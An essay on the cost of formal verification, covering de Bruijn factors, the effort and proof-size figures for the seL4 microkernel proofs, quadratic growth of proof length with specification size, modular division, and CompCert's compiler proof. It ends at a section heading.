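AI has drastically changed the labour figure. In *The part of Navier-Stokes no one is talking about*, Cook applies the rule of forty hours per textbook page to a 166-page paper in which OpenAI settled a long-standing question about the equations of fluid flow. Cook assumes that a research page takes twenty times as much effort as a textbook page, which gives 132,800 person-hours. OpenAI verified the proof in Lean in 17 hours. The multiplier is a guess, and the comparison is between human labour and computing time. But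 even at the textbook rate, 166 pages would have taken a person 6,640 hours, or more than three years of full-time work.

In 2000 Wiedijk expected people to start using proof assistants for serious work once the de Bruijn factor dropped below some threshold. It now looks as though the factor didn't need to drop. The odd-order proof became much longer when AI agents wrote it, and Claude's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem runs to millions of lines, but people now have to spend fewer hours on each page.

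### A test: the Jordan curve theorem

If the factor really were a constant four, we could use it to predict how much work it would take to formalise a claim whose background nobody has formalised. A good example from Wiedijk's cost estimate is the Jordan curve theorem, which states that a closed curve in the plane that never crosses itself divides the plane into an inside and an outside. A textbook on complex analysis probably gives it only a few lines.

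Suppose the theorem takes five lines on a forty-line page, or about 0.4 KB. With a de Bruijn factor of four, the formal text would be about 1.5 KB, which would take about a day to write at 2.5 person-years per megabyte. Members of the Mizar project had been working on the theorem since 1992. When Wiedijk wrote, they had spent around four person-years and produced about 30 articles, and they had not finished. Mizar articles average 70 KB, so 30 of them contain about 2,100 KB. The estimates for both text and labour are therefore too low by a factor of more than a thousand.

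Part of the excess came from the choice of proof. Wiedijk thinks the project would probably have finished already if it had followed a more abstract one. The prediction would still have been wrong, because no proof of the theorem fits into 1.5 KB without a library to support it.

The prediction fails because de Bruijn's constant was for very meticulous texts translated from the beginning. Landau's book starts from axioms and proves what it uses, so whatever a page depends on is either on that page or on an earlier one that Jutting had already translated. The five lines on the Jordan curve theorem depend on a proof given elsewhere. If the factor of four held for that proof and everything it depends on, 2,100 KB of Mizar would correspond to about 175 pages of ordinary mathematics, none of it in the complex analysis book.

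The effort also depends on what has already been formalized. By 2005 Barendregt and Wiedijk could list a complete formal proof of the theorem in HOL. Anyone who builds on that proof can cite the theorem in one line, which reduces the de Bruijn factor for the same textbook passage to around one.

A better rule would multiply four by the length of all the mathematics that a claim needs and the library lacks, but nobody knows that length at the start. Nie and colleagues gave their system three books, of which it consulted 357 pages. It then followed the proofs' dependencies to another 680 pages in twelve more books and papers. It often discovered that it needed a result only when it couldn't finish a proof without it.

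## How much work the seL4 proof took

When no de Bruijn factor is available, the best way to judge the effort a proof about software requires is to ask people who have finished one how long it took. The seL4 project is an unusually useful example because its members published the size of each part of their proof and estimated the time spent on it.

A kernel is the part of an operating system with full control of the hardware, so a bug in it can damage anything on the machine. seL4 is a microkernel, a kernel with only the functions that need this control. It switches between threads (separately running programs or parts of programs), passes messages between them and controls their access to memory. Device drivers and the rest of the operating system run as ordinary programs. seL4 has 8,700 lines of C and 600 lines of assembly code. A team at NICTA, an Australian research centre, finished the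 first proof in July 2009, using Isabelle.

### What the team proved and what it assumed

Klein, Andronick and colleagues, in *seL4*, describe the kernel at three levels of detail. The abstract specification states what each operation may do. The executable specification also fixes how the kernel does it, and comes from a prototype in the programming language Haskell. The third level is the C code. The scheduler, which chooses the next thread to run, looks like this at the three levels:

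```
abstract:    switch to any runnable thread, or to the idle thread
executable:  search the queues from the highest priority down and
             switch to the first runnable thread;
             if there is none, switch to the idle thread
C:           the same search, with arrays and pointers
```

The team proved that the C code refines the executable specification and that the executable specification refines the abstract one, so the C code also refines the abstract specification. Like the compiler proofs, both proofs relate the states at two levels, but in the other direction. They require that every step at the lower level have a matching step at the upper one.

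The abstract specification lets the kernel pick the idle thread at any time, so a scheduler that ran only the idle thread would satisfy it. The executable specification rules this out by requiring the scheduler to search for a runnable thread.

The theorem also covers malicious programs, because the model lets programs change any memory they can access. The theorem implies that the kernel never crashes, follows a null pointer or gets stuck in an infinite loop.

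The 2009 proof depended on the assumptions that the hardware, the C compiler and the assembly code were correct, and that the kernel managed the processor's caches properly. It also left out the 1,200 lines of C that start the kernel, so it covered 7,500 of the 8,700 lines.

The team later removed the need to trust the compiler. Klein, Andronick and colleagues (2014), in *Comprehensive Formal Verification of an OS Microkernel*, describe a tool that compares the machine code with the C code one function at a time. The tool took about two person-years to develop and apply. The team had first tried compiling seL4 with CompCert, a verified compiler, but the verified kernel crashed because the scripts that joined the compiled pieces relied on GCC behavior that the C standard does not guarantee. Neither the seL4 proof nor the CompCert proof covered those scripts.

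Some practical evidence suggests that the remaining assumptions are reasonable. *Provably Trustworthy Systems* (Klein, Andronick and colleagues, 2017) describes a US military research programme that put seL4 into autonomous vehicles, including a helicopter. Professional attackers who had succeeded against earlier versions of the vehicles got full control of a Linux virtual machine running on the kernel but could not break out of it.

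### Which figure answers which question

People often summarise the project as 20 person-years and 200,000 lines of proof. *Benchmarking Crimes Meet Formal Verification* (2025) objects that both figures include work not specific to seL4. The two refinement proofs have 110,000 and 55,000 lines, for a total of 165,000 written by hand. The other 35,000 are frameworks, libraries and proofs that tools generated. The research group's own summary, Trustworthy Systems' *Proof Statistics*, describes all 200,000 lines as manually written, which doesn't fit this breakdown. The abstract specification, the claim these proofs support, has 4,900 lines.

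The time breaks down in a similar way. Most of these figures come from the 2014 article, which calls them rough, conservative estimates:

| Question | Person-years |
|---|---|
| How long did the kernel take to design, write and test? | 2.2 |
| How long did the seL4 proof take, without tools and libraries? | 11 |
| How long did it take with specifications, tools and libraries? | 20.5 |
| How long did the kernel and the proof take together? | 22.7 |
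| How long did the whole project take? | about 25 |
| How long would a similar kernel and proof take the second time? | 8 (a forecast) |

The sources differ slightly on what the 25 person-years cover. Trustworthy Systems describes them as the total for design, documentation, implementation and verification. Klein, in *From a Verified Kernel Towards Verified Systems*, describes them as the effort spent on verification, including exploratory work and models that the team later didn't use. He also attributes 12 person-years to the kernel verification itself rather than 11, perhaps because he includes the half-year spent on the specifications.

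For somebody who wants to verify another program with existing tools, the most relevant figures are the 11 person-years spent on the seL4 proof itself and the 2.2 spent writing the kernel. They give a verification burden (the effort of proving a program correct divided by the effort of writing it) of five. With the work on tools and libraries included, the burden is about nine.

The project's publications also compare its cost with that of ordinary software, and the result depends heavily on which figure they use. A standard cost model estimates that a conventional team would need four person-years to write a kernel of this size. In 2014, Klein and colleagues concluded that verified software costs only about twice as much as conventional software, but they used the eight person-years they expected a second attempt to take. In 2017, Klein and colleagues gave a factor of about five, which is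 closer to what the project actually spent.

The published dollar costs vary too. Klein gives $700 per line of code for the whole project and less than $350 for the kernel verification alone. The 2014 article gives $362 per line for the kernel and the proof together. Most of the gap between $700 and $362 comes from the price of labour. If both figures refer to the 8,700 lines of C, the $700 figure implies about $240,000 per person-year and the $362 figure about $140,000.

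In *Mathematically Verified Software Kernels* (2014), Potts, Bourquin and colleagues compare the $362 per line, plus $78 for later security proofs, with an industry rule of thumb of $1,000 per line for software certified to a high security standard. They conclude that affordability "is no longer a barrier to security". Some of them worked for General Dynamics, which planned to put seL4 into products. Klein had called this kind of comparison "not entirely fair", since certification involves more than verification and mostly concerns security rather than correctness. The comparison does suggest that proof can compete on price where a buyer would otherwise pay for that level of certification, though this applies to very little software.

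### Where the lemmas went

Proving the first refinement took about eight person-years, with 80% spent on establishing invariants and 20% on showing that the two specifications correspond. Invariants took about 6.4 of the 11 person-years of work specific to seL4. There are about 75 invariants on the abstract specification and 80 on the executable one. The team avoided proving any on the C code, which is one reason the second refinement took only three person-years.

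Some invariants are simple. For example, no two objects overlap in memory, and every reference points to an object of the right type. Others concern data structures, such as that the links in a doubly linked list agree in both directions. The invariants that took the most work to prove describe how seL4's own algorithms work, and many of those are needed because the kernel has to delete objects safely.

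Programs use the kernel's objects through capabilities, which are tokens that identify an object and grant the right to use it. When a program has finished with a region of memory, the kernel can turn it into new objects of a different type. If a reference to an old object survived, the kernel might treat part of a page table as a thread. To avoid a slow search of the whole memory for such references, seL4 keeps its capabilities in a tree and checks whether the region's capability has any descendants, which takes a single pointer comparison.

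In simplified form, this shortcut is safe because of three invariants:

1. If an object contains references to other objects, a capability to it exists somewhere.
2. Every capability to an object in the region is a descendant of the region's capability.
3. If one object refers to another, the second contains a reference that leads back to the first.

Suppose the region's capability has no descendants. The second invariant then implies that there are no capabilities to the objects in the region, and the first implies that those objects contain no references. The third invariant requires an object to contain a reference back to anything that refers to it. These objects contain no references, so nothing refers to them and the kernel can reuse their memory.

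None of these statements appears in the claim that the C code refines the abstract specification. They play the same role as the flag in the printer example, but there are far more of them, and every kernel operation has to preserve each one. For example, an invariant about the scheduler's queues requires a proof that no other code in the kernel overwrites a pointer in those queues. Many functions in the abstract specification have dozens of invariant lemmas. *Proof Engineering* (Klein, Matichuk and colleagues, 2015) reports that by 2015 the team had stated 22,000 lemmas and proved 95,000. Presumably tools generated most of the difference.

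The usual way to reduce this work is to divide a program into parts that don't affect one another. *Benchmarking Crimes Meet Formal Verification* (2025) argues that this is hardly possible for seL4, because a microkernel's designers have already removed everything that is easy to separate. Klein expected ordinary applications to be easier to divide, so the effort seL4 required is not a reliable guide to the effort for other software of the same size. A team that tried to verify another kernel, UCLA Secure Unix, in the 1970s also concluded that invariants accounted for most of the work, after completing only 20% of the implementation proofs in five person-years.

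### What happened when the kernel changed

The amount of new code was a poor guide to the amount of new proof. Small local optimisations took about a day to write and two or three days to verify. A new system call that combined several existing ones took a day to design and implement, and less than a week to verify. In one case the proof saved work, because the invariants let the developers cut an optimisation from about 20 lines to one.

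A larger change added interrupts, page tables and address spaces. It modified 12% of the Haskell prototype and added another 37%. The programming took several months and the verification took 1.5 to 2 person-years, about 32% of the time already spent on verification. The old invariants needed only minor adjustments. Most of the work went into new invariants, which the team had to prove for the whole kernel and not just for the new features.

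Adding the reply capability, a token that lets a program answer a message once, affected less than 5% of the code but took about one person-year to verify, or 17% of the original proof effort. Until then, the kernel had created and deleted capabilities only under controlled conditions. Now it had to create one whenever a program sent a message that needed an answer, and delete it straight after use. The team had to prove that the conditions for doing this safely held in many new places. Where they didn't, it had to write special proofs or change the invariants, and then prove each changed invariant for the whole kernel.

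Proving further claims about the same code took much less work. The team proved in 7.4 person-months that programs cannot change data or gain access rights without authorisation. They estimate that this would have taken at least ten times as long without the refinement proof, which let them prove the claim for the abstract specification and transfer the result to the code. Proving confidentiality, which means that programs cannot read data without authorisation, took 40.7 person-months. The abstract specification left some choices open, and a kernel could leak information through the way it made them. The team spent almost half of the time removing these choices and repairing the earlier proofs.

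### Effort grows in line with the length of the proof

In *Productivity for proof engineering* (2014), Staples, Jeffery and colleagues compared person-weeks of effort with lines of proof in nine projects connected with the seL4 verification. They found strong linear relationships, both for whole projects and for individuals, so a proof twice as long took about twice as much work.

The figures in the 2014 article fit this well. With 52 weeks to a year, the rates are:

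| Proof | Lines | Effort | Weeks per 1,000 lines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abstract to executable specification | 110,000 | 8 person-years | 3.8 |
| Executable specification to C | 55,000 | 3 person-years | 2.8 |
| Control of changes and access rights | 10,500 | 7.4 person-months | 3.1 |
| Optimised message passing | 5,913 | 5 person-months | 3.7 |

The longest proof is almost 19 times as long as the shortest, but the time per line is nearly the same. A larger system seems to need more lines of proof, but not more time per line. This is surprising, because each line might be expected to take longer in a larger and more tangled proof.

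The relationship is less useful for planning, because nobody knows a proof's length until it is finished. A specification is available much earlier, but *Empirical Study Towards a Leading Indicator for Cost of Formal Software Verification* (Matichuk, Murray and colleagues, 2015) found that proof length grows with the square of the statement's length.

All nine projects also came out of the same verification effort. In *Formal Methods at Scale*, Shankar estimates the cost of other projects at three to four weeks per 1,000 lines, but trusts this rate only to within a factor of ten, because the number of lines depends heavily on how much the tools can automate. The rate applies only to human labour, and researchers now use seL4's lemmas to test AI provers.

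### From 200,000 lines to more than 600,000

By 2014 the proofs and specifications had grown to 480,000 lines, although the kernel still had only about 10,000 lines of code. Most of the growth came from proving more about the kernel. By 2017 there were more than 600,000 lines of proof, including proofs about software that runs on the kernel. That was almost half the size of the Archive of Formal Proofs, which then had 1.4 million lines.

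The total is probably higher now, because the proofs have since been extended to more kinds of processor. The seL4 Foundation, for example, has announced that the security proofs for 64-bit Arm are complete. A member of the team said in 2015 that verification is fast but maintenance is "forever." Any change to the kernel can break existing proofs, so all of them need upkeep.

### What is still unproved for programs that use the kernel

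In July 2026, seventeen years after the first proof, Sison pointed out in *Two interfaces for seL4 kernel verification* that nobody had proved that the abstract specification matches what seL4's reference manual tells programmers about system calls. Anyone who wants to verify a program running on seL4 needs statements of the form "if this is true before the call, then that is true after it". Researchers who verified the main loop of the seL4 Microkit, a library for building systems on the kernel, had to assume such statements.

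For example, a program can call Recv to wait for a signal. When the call returns, the program should have the signal, and the kernel should not have changed anything else the program relies on. The existing lemmas are too general to prove this even when a signal is already waiting. If no signal is waiting, the kernel suspends the program and runs others, which may make any number of unrelated system calls before one of them sends a signal. The refinement theorem covers one entry into the kernel at a time, so a proof about Recv has to combine the first entry, the last one and everything in between.

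According to Sison, no earlier kernel verification seems to have attempted this for a call that waits for another program. The proofs were almost complete for a few cases, and the work will then have to cover the other system calls.

The original proofs also do not cover timing leaks, because their model of the machine has no notion of time. In a timing leak, one program reveals a secret to another through the processor's caches, by affecting how fast the second program runs. Sison and colleagues are now extending the proofs to cover these leaks, but this requires hardware that can clear or divide up the caches and similar components. The x86 and Arm processors that the group's researchers tested lacked some of the necessary instructions, which an experimental RISC-V design now has.

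## Proof size grows faster than the size of the claim

Effort in the seL4 projects grew in line with proof length, so Matichuk and colleagues looked for a way to estimate that length from the statement to be proved. They measured 15,018 lemmas and about 215,000 lines of Isabelle proof from four parts of the seL4 verification and two other large developments, JinjaThreads (about a Java-like language) and SATSolverVerification (about programs that solve problems in Boolean logic). Within each development, proof size grew roughly with the square of statement size.

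### How to measure a statement and its proof

Matichuk (2018) explains both measures in *Automation for Proof Engineering*. The size of a proof is the number of lines it takes to state and prove the lemma and every lemma it depends on, each counted once. Definitions don't count, and neither do lemmas from other developments, because a new project can use those lemmas without proving them again. The size of a statement is the number of different defined terms needed to write it, including the terms in their definitions, and so on down to basic logic.

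In Matichuk's example, A and B come from earlier work. A takes 100 defined terms to write out in full, and B takes another 200.

```
C  means:  (not A) or (not B)
E  means:  B or C, but not both

lemma 1:   if E, then A or (not B)
lemma 2:   if E and B, then A
```

The statement of lemma 1 has size 306: 100 for A, 200 for B, one each for C and E, and one each for the logical terms "not", "or", "or, but not both" and "if". Its proof takes 11 lines. The proof of lemma 2 takes three lines but uses lemma 1, so its size is 14 lines, including the 11 for lemma 1.

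Some statements mention things that have nothing to do with why they are true. "C or not C" has a size of about 300, although it is true whatever C means. Matichuk corrected for this with an "idealised" size, which leaves out every term whose definition the proof never uses. The correction mattered most for seL4's confidentiality proof, where many lemmas mention the whole abstract specification but state general facts that have very short proofs. Using idealised sizes raised R² for that proof from 0.15 to 0.73. (R² is 1 if a curve passes through every point and 0 if it fits no better than the average.)

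Matichuk fitted the curve ax² + bx + c to each development, where x is the size of the statement. The last column below gives the value of that curve at the main theorem's idealised size.

| Development | Lemmas | R² | Size of main theorem | Lines of proof | Lines according to the curve |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| seL4, abstract invariants | 2,790 | 0.94 | 949 | 32,214 | 34,900 |
| seL4, first refinement | 4,143 | 0.80 | 1,746 | 67,856 | 57,100 |
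| seL4, control of changes | 724 | 0.89 | 1,083 | 8,116 | 6,100 |
| seL4, confidentiality | 1,665 | 0.73 | 1,323 | 19,579 | 9,200 |
| JinjaThreads | 5,215 | 0.69 | 453 | 39,821 | 16,900 |
| SATSolverVerification | 481 | 0.80 | 57 | 21,788 | 9,200 |

Straight lines and exponential curves fitted badly. A cubic fitted only marginally better than a quadratic, and its leading coefficient was tiny. A quadratic therefore describes these six developments fairly well, but the R² values probably overstate the evidence because the 15,018 points are far from independent. The proof of a large lemma includes the proofs of the smaller lemmas it depends on.

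The curves are much less useful for estimating the cost of a new project. The multiplier a ranges from 0.006 to 4.1, a factor of nearly 700. The main theorem about SAT solvers needs 57 terms and seL4's confidentiality theorem needs 1,323, yet their proofs are about the same length. Even with the right multiplier, the curve gives less than half the true length for three of the six main theorems, and the main theorem is what a planner cares about. The idealised size also can't be known until the proof is finished, although Klein and colleagues suggest that an engineer could remove the obviously irrelevant terms by hand.

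Blanchette and colleagues repeated the analysis on the whole Archive of Formal Proofs. About 50 of its 215 articles had an R² above 0.7, and about half had an R² below 0.5 or too few lemmas to fit a curve. The best fits were mostly in software verification, but even there the multipliers ranged from 0.07 to 21. In one article that formalises a language, nearly every lemma mentions the same large definition, so most statements have the same size whether their proofs are long or short.

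No formula could predict proof size for every program. As Matichuk points out, a few lines of code can search for a counterexample to Fermat's Last Theorem, and proving that the search never succeeds is as hard as proving the theorem. But a complicated program of 100,000 lines is trivial to verify if its main function is supposed to return immediately and does. Trustworthy Systems' *Proof Measurement and Estimation* lists the size of the proof for a given specification and correct implementation among its research challenges.

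### Why the square is plausible

Matichuk's explanation is that a typical project has to prove n properties of k lines of code, which takes about n × k lines of proof. Suppose a kernel has ten operations and ten invariants. Every operation has to preserve every invariant, so there are 100 things to prove. If the kernel doubles to twenty operations and the new features bring ten more invariants, there are 400 things to prove. The new invariants have to hold for the old operations too, because any part of the kernel's state might affect any other part.

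Quadratic growth depends on the number of properties growing with the code. If the only claim is that the program never follows a null pointer, the number of properties might stay the same as the code grows, and the proof might grow in proportion to the code. Matichuk expects the quadratic relationship to hold most consistently for invariants over code that isn't modular, which describes seL4 well.

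The history of seL4 only loosely fits the rule that work grows with the square of size. If the reply capability had made the kernel 5% larger, the rule would give about 10% more work, but the actual increase was 17%. For the larger change, which added 37% to the Haskell prototype, the rule would give 88% more work, but the actual increase was 32%.

Klein and colleagues extend the argument from specifications to code. For seL4's system calls, the length of the C code is closely proportional to the length of the executable specification, with a correlation of 0.95. If effort is proportional to proof length, and proof length to the square of specification length, then effort should grow with the square of code length. Matichuk concludes that verifying 100,000 lines of code would probably take tens of millions of lines of proof. However, one of the three studies behind this argument counted lines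 of specification and another counted defined terms, and nobody has shown that these grow together.

### What proof-to-code ratios leave out

Papers on verified systems often report a proof-to-code ratio, the number of lines of proof for each line of code. Gernot Heiser, who helped to develop seL4, calls this ratio "a meaningless metric" in *Benchmarking Crimes Meet Formal Verification*. He found a peer-reviewed paper that gave a ratio of 20 for seL4 and between 5 and 15 for five other systems. These figures make it look as if verification has become much more efficient since seL4.

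The ratio of proof size to code size is a poor basis for comparison, partly because the same code can have a weak specification or a strong one. Showing that a sorting function returns a list of the right length takes a much shorter proof than showing that it sorts. The same specification can also have a short implementation or a long one. Finally, the ratio is a fair basis for comparison only if proof and code grow in proportion, and Heiser thinks they don't, because proof size grows with the square of the size of the claim.

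Some recent machine-written proofs support the first point. *Scaling Lean Theorem Proving for Real-World Code Verification* (2026) reports 1,054 of them, with a median length of 104 lines, and gives details for five Rust programs. The longest of the five programs, at 67 lines, has the shortest proof, at 336 lines. The program is a kind of sorting function, but its theorem covers only whether it finishes without error and how long its output is. A 55-line program needed a proof of 1,167 lines because its theorem compares two runs of the program through six loop components. The five proofs are 5 to 22 times as long as their programs. These are selected cases, so they don't show how common such differences are.

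Heiser also gives the length of each system's specification. All lengths in the table are in thousands of lines. CertiKOS is a kernel, SeKVM is a hypervisor and Ironclad is a set of secure applications. The last column, which Heiser doesn't give, is the proof length divided by the square of the specification length.

| System | Proving | Code | Specification | Proof | Proof-to-code ratio | Proof-to-specification ratio | Proof / specification² |
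|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| seL4 | interactive | 8.5 | 4.9 | 165 | 19 | 34 | 6.9 |
| CertiKOS | interactive | 6.5 | 1.4 | 95 | 15 | 68 | 48 |
| SeKVM | interactive | 3.8 | 1.7 | 24 | 6.4 | 14 | 8.3 |
| Ironclad | automatic | 7.0 | 3.5 | 33 | 4.8 | 9.5 | 2.7 |
| "XXX" (unnamed) | automatic | 0.5 | 0.6 | 5 | 10 | 8.3 | 14 |
| "YYY" (unnamed) | automatic | 4.6 | 2.3 | 11 | 2.3 | 4.6 | 2.1 |

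The ranking depends on the measure. seL4 has the highest proof-to-code ratio of the six systems, but it has the least proof relative to the square of its specification's size among the three whose teams used interactive proving.

The values in the last column would all be equal if proof length were the same multiple of the specification's length squared in all six systems, but the largest is 23 times the smallest. The proof-to-specification ratio varies by a factor of 15, and the proof-to-code ratio that Heiser rejects varies by a factor of only 8. Six systems are still too few to rule out a square law. The best-fitting power of the specification's length is about 1.2, with a 95% confidence interval from below 0 to 3, so the data are compatible with a linear relationship, a square law or no relationship.

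When Heiser treats interactive and automatic proving separately, the values for seL4 and SeKVM are close to each other, and so are those for Ironclad and YYY. The other two of the six systems, XXX and CertiKOS, remain exceptions. XXX is very small, and Heiser suspects that at that size the proof's linear and constant terms matter more than the squared term. Heiser gives no reason for CertiKOS's long proof. Klein and colleagues cite CertiKOS for its verification of concurrency, where several processors may run kernel code at once, and this might explain part of the proof's length.

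Heiser warns against reading too much into so few systems and doesn't claim that the square of specification size predicts their proof sizes. Matichuk's results compare lemmas within one development, so they don't imply that different developments share a multiplier. Heiser is right that a proof-to-code ratio doesn't show which team worked more efficiently, and neither does dividing proof size by the square of specification size.

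### Dividing a system into modules

If the square does hold within a project, there is a large saving to be had from dividing the system into parts. Let S be the length of the specification and c the multiplier, and suppose the system divides into k equal modules that have nothing to do with one another:

```
proof for the whole system   =  c × S²
proof for one module         =  c × (S/k)²      =  c × S²/k²
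proof for all k modules      =  k × c × S²/k²   =  c × S²/k
```

Splitting a system into two modules halves the amount of proof needed, and splitting it into ten reduces it to a tenth, because pairs of parts in different modules no longer have to be checked together.

Better tools reduce c instead, but halving c lets the specification grow by only 41% for the same amount of proof. Klein and colleagues describe Cogent, a programming language whose compiler also proves that the C code it generates is correct. The effort per 100 lines fell from 1.65 person-months for seL4 to about 0.69 for a file system written in Cogent, though the file-system proof covered only two operations. Cogent also reduces n, in terms of Matichuk's explanation, because it makes some invariants unnecessary. For example, the language guarantees that objects in memory don't overlap, so nobody had to prove it.

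Heiser calls the calculation for modules "vastly over-simplified". Each module's specification must include an interface that states what the other modules can expect from it, so the specifications add up to more than the original. If every interface takes the same number of lines, dividing the system further stops reducing the total proof size once the interface makes up half of each module's specification. The calculation also leaves out the proof that the modules together satisfy the specification of the whole system.

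Good interfaces also may not exist. Donaldson (2026), in *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back*, quotes members of the seL4 project, who found that "interfaces are rarely small or stable". They divided the proof work among people, but that is a much weaker kind of division than having modules that can be verified separately. The kernel itself is hard to divide, and in Heiser's experience, systems presented as similar but more modular have given up some generality or performance.

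The prospects are better for the software that runs on top of the kernel. In *Fast, Secure, Adaptable*, Heiser, Velickovic and colleagues (2025) cite the quadratic growth of proof size as a reason for building LionsOS, an operating system, from small modules with narrow interfaces. A network driver, for example, only translates between a device and a standard interface, and a separate module shares the device among programs. seL4 isolates the modules from each other, so it should be possible to verify each one independently. LionsOS outperformed Linux in tests that involved a lot of switching between modules, although the usual objection to such designs is that this switching is slow. It is meant for embedded systems such as cars and aircraft, where the designers know all the components in advance. Its developers left verification for later, so LionsOS doesn't yet show how much proof the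 design saves.

### A specification ten times the size of seL4's

Suppose somebody wants to verify a system with a specification of 49,000 lines, ten times as long as seL4's. The table assumes the square law with seL4's multiplier, and effort in proportion to the length of the proof:

| System | Lines of proof | Person-years |
|---|---|---|
| seL4 | 165,000 | 11 |
| Ten times the specification, verified as a whole | 16.5 million | 1,100 |
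| The same, as ten independent modules | 1.65 million | 110 |
| The same, with 40% more specification for interfaces | 3.2 million | 220 |

Klein and colleagues give a slightly different formula, in which effort is ten person-weeks plus 3.35 person-weeks for each thousand lines of proof. With 46 working weeks in a year, this gives about 1,200 person-years for the undivided system.

The third row shows the proof size if proof grew in proportion to the specification, so perfect division would cancel the effect of the square. In the last row, interfaces that add 40% to the specification nearly double the proof, because 1.4² is 1.96. The modules' specifications could total 3.2 times the original before the saving disappeared, but the table leaves out the proof that the modules work together.

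These figures depend heavily on the multiplier. The undivided system would need 5 million lines of proof with YYY's multiplier and 116 million with CertiKOS's. A multiplier taken from seL4 may be too high for ordinary software.

The formula also underestimates the proof needed for very small modules. If the system were split into a hundred modules, each would have 490 lines of specification and 1,650 lines of proof. The whole system would then need 165,000 lines of proof, no more than seL4 has. XXX has a specification of about 600 lines, for which seL4's multiplier gives 2,500 lines of proof. Its proof is about 5,000 lines long, even though its team used automatic proving.

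The person-year estimates are for proofs written by people. Donaldson lists the quadratic growth in proof size as one reason formal methods were hard to scale before recent advances in AI, and thinks AI may now change this. A proof of 16.5 million lines would once have been infeasible, but Claude's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem is similarly long. That proof is in mathematics, so it doesn't show how the length of an AI-written proof grows with the size of a program's specification.

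## CompCert and the method of verifying a checker instead

A compiler is easier than a microkernel to divide into parts that developers can verify separately, because it already works as a series of translations. CompCert's developers used this structure to divide up the proof. For some of the hardest algorithms, they left the algorithm unverified and proved only that a small program checks its answers correctly. The same method works for some answers from AI.

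CompCert, developed by Xavier Leroy, Blazy and others, compiles C to assembly code for several kinds of processor. A proof about C code is of little use if the compiler changes what the code does, as compilers sometimes do. *Formally verifying a compiler* (Leroy, 2016) quotes a group that spent three years testing compilers on random C programs and reported more than 325 bugs. As of early 2011, the development version of CompCert was the only compiler they had tested in which they could not find cases of wrong code, after using about six years of processor time to look for them.

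### What the theorem states

CompCert's theorem compares the observable behavior of two programs. A behavior records whether the program finishes, crashes or runs forever, along with all its input and output. Internal steps don't count, so the compiler may change them. In simplified form, the theorem is:

```
for every C program S, assembly program A and behavior b:
  if compile S = ok A and A can behave as b,
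  then S can behave as some b′, where b equals b′ or improves on it
```

The theorem allows A to have fewer behaviors than S, because C leaves some choices to the compiler. Suppose three functions a, b and c each print their own name. A program that computes a() + b() + c() may print the letters in any of six orders, and the compiled program needs to produce only one of them.

C also assigns no meaning to errors such as writing past the end of an array. "Improves on" means that if a C program prints "hello" and then makes such an error, the compiled program must still print "hello" but may do anything after that. The guarantee is useful only for C programs that never make such errors, and somebody has to establish that separately.

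If every behavior of the C program meets some specification that rules out crashes, every behavior of the compiled program meets it too. *A formally verified compiler back-end* (Leroy, 2009) gives the example of a program that must print a prime number and prints 7. A compiled version that printed 11 would still meet the specification, but CompCert's theorem rules it out. Because the theorem is this strict, nobody has to prove anything new about the compiler for each program and specification.

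A compiler that rejected every program would also satisfy the theorem. The 2009 proof assumes unlimited memory, so a compiled program can still run out of stack space and crash when the source program would have had enough.

### One proof for each pass

CompCert translates programs into assembly code through a series of intermediate languages, each usually a little closer to the machine. CompCert (2025) documents a version with 20 translation steps, or passes, each with its own code and proof files. The proofs follow the pattern from Blazy's lectures, in which related states stay related as the program runs before and after a pass, and they also show that both versions of the program have the same input and output.

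CompCert's final theorem starts from what the compiled program does, as seL4's refinement proofs do. Most of the proofs of individual passes start from the program before the pass and show that whatever it does, the program after the pass can also do. This is easier because a pass often turns one step into several. A function call can be a single step in the source, but the machine has to move the arguments into registers, jump, reserve stack space and save the return address. Partway through, the machine is in a state that matches no state of the source program. A proof that started from the machine's steps would have to account for all such states.

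The developers can then reverse the result because the assembly language is deterministic, meaning that a program has only one behavior for given inputs. If the source program can behave as b, the compiled program can too, and b is its only behavior. So the compiled program does only what the source program could have done. A separate argument covers the choice of evaluation order.

Joining the proofs for the individual passes takes almost no work, because if two passes each preserve behavior, so does running one after the other. In *Formal verification of a realistic compiler*, Leroy calls this trivial to show. Each pass of a compiler has the same specification as the whole compiler, whereas in most systems the modules do different jobs, so joining them takes a separate proof.

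The intermediate languages also don't appear in the final theorem. According to Leroy's 2016 slides, a reader who wants to know what the theorem means has to understand about 7,400 lines, which define C, the assembly language, machine arithmetic and memory, but can ignore the 10,000 lines of the compiler itself. That is still much more reading than for the odd-order theorem, whose definitions fit on one page.

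### What the lines are for

CompCert has grown considerably since the first publications:

| Date | What the figures cover | Lines | Person-years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2009 | The back end, which produces PowerPC assembly code | 37,000 | 2 |
| 2009 | The whole verified compiler | 42,000 | 3 |
| 2016 | The same, for more of C and more processors | 60,000 | 6 |
| 2018 | The same, after further growth | 100,000 | 6 |

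The last row comes from AbsInt's *The structure of CompCert*, an overview based on a 2018 paper. Its figure for person-years is probably out of date, because it stayed the same after 2016 while the text grew by two thirds. The four rows give rates of 2.8 to 5.2 person-weeks per 1,000 lines. The rate for seL4 was similar, although CompCert's lines include the compiler as well as the proof.

Leroy's paper on the back end divides its text as follows:

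| Part | Lines | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The compiler, written in Rocq | 5,382 | 14% |
| Semantics of the languages | 3,718 | 10% |
| Statements of lemmas and theorems, and supporting definitions | 7,980 | 21% |
| Proofs | 16,543 | 44% |
| Directives, module declarations and custom proof commands | 2,902 | 8% |
| Compiler code in OCaml, outside the proof | 1,045 | 3% |

The compiler and the semantics together make up 24% of the text, and the lemmas and their proofs 65%. Leroy says the verification is about six times the size of the program.

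Most passes took between 1,500 and 3,000 lines. The longest, at over 3,300, was the final translation to PowerPC, which is conceptually simple but has many cases. The lemmas in these proofs are mostly local. For example, one pass replaces calculations with their results when those are already known. Its proof needs lemmas about predicting the values of variables, but the pass that lays out the stack doesn't depend on them. In seL4, by contrast, every operation has to preserve every invariant. A new pass in CompCert adds one more proof and leaves most of the others unchanged, so the total size of the proofs should grow roughly in proportion to the number of passes.

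Moving CompCert's back end to ARM processors is a good test of this. The move took about three weeks, plus another three to separate out the processor-dependent parts. About 28,000 lines applied to both processors, and ARM needed 8,800 new ones. By comparison, seL4's reply capability, a small change to the code, took about a person-year to verify. The comparison somewhat favors CompCert, since the ARM proofs could follow the PowerPC ones.

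The interfaces also take work. Each intermediate language needs 300 to 600 lines of semantics, and all the passes depend on one memory model. Leroy warned in 2016 that adding a single feature to a language can affect its whole semantics.

### Checking an answer instead of verifying an algorithm

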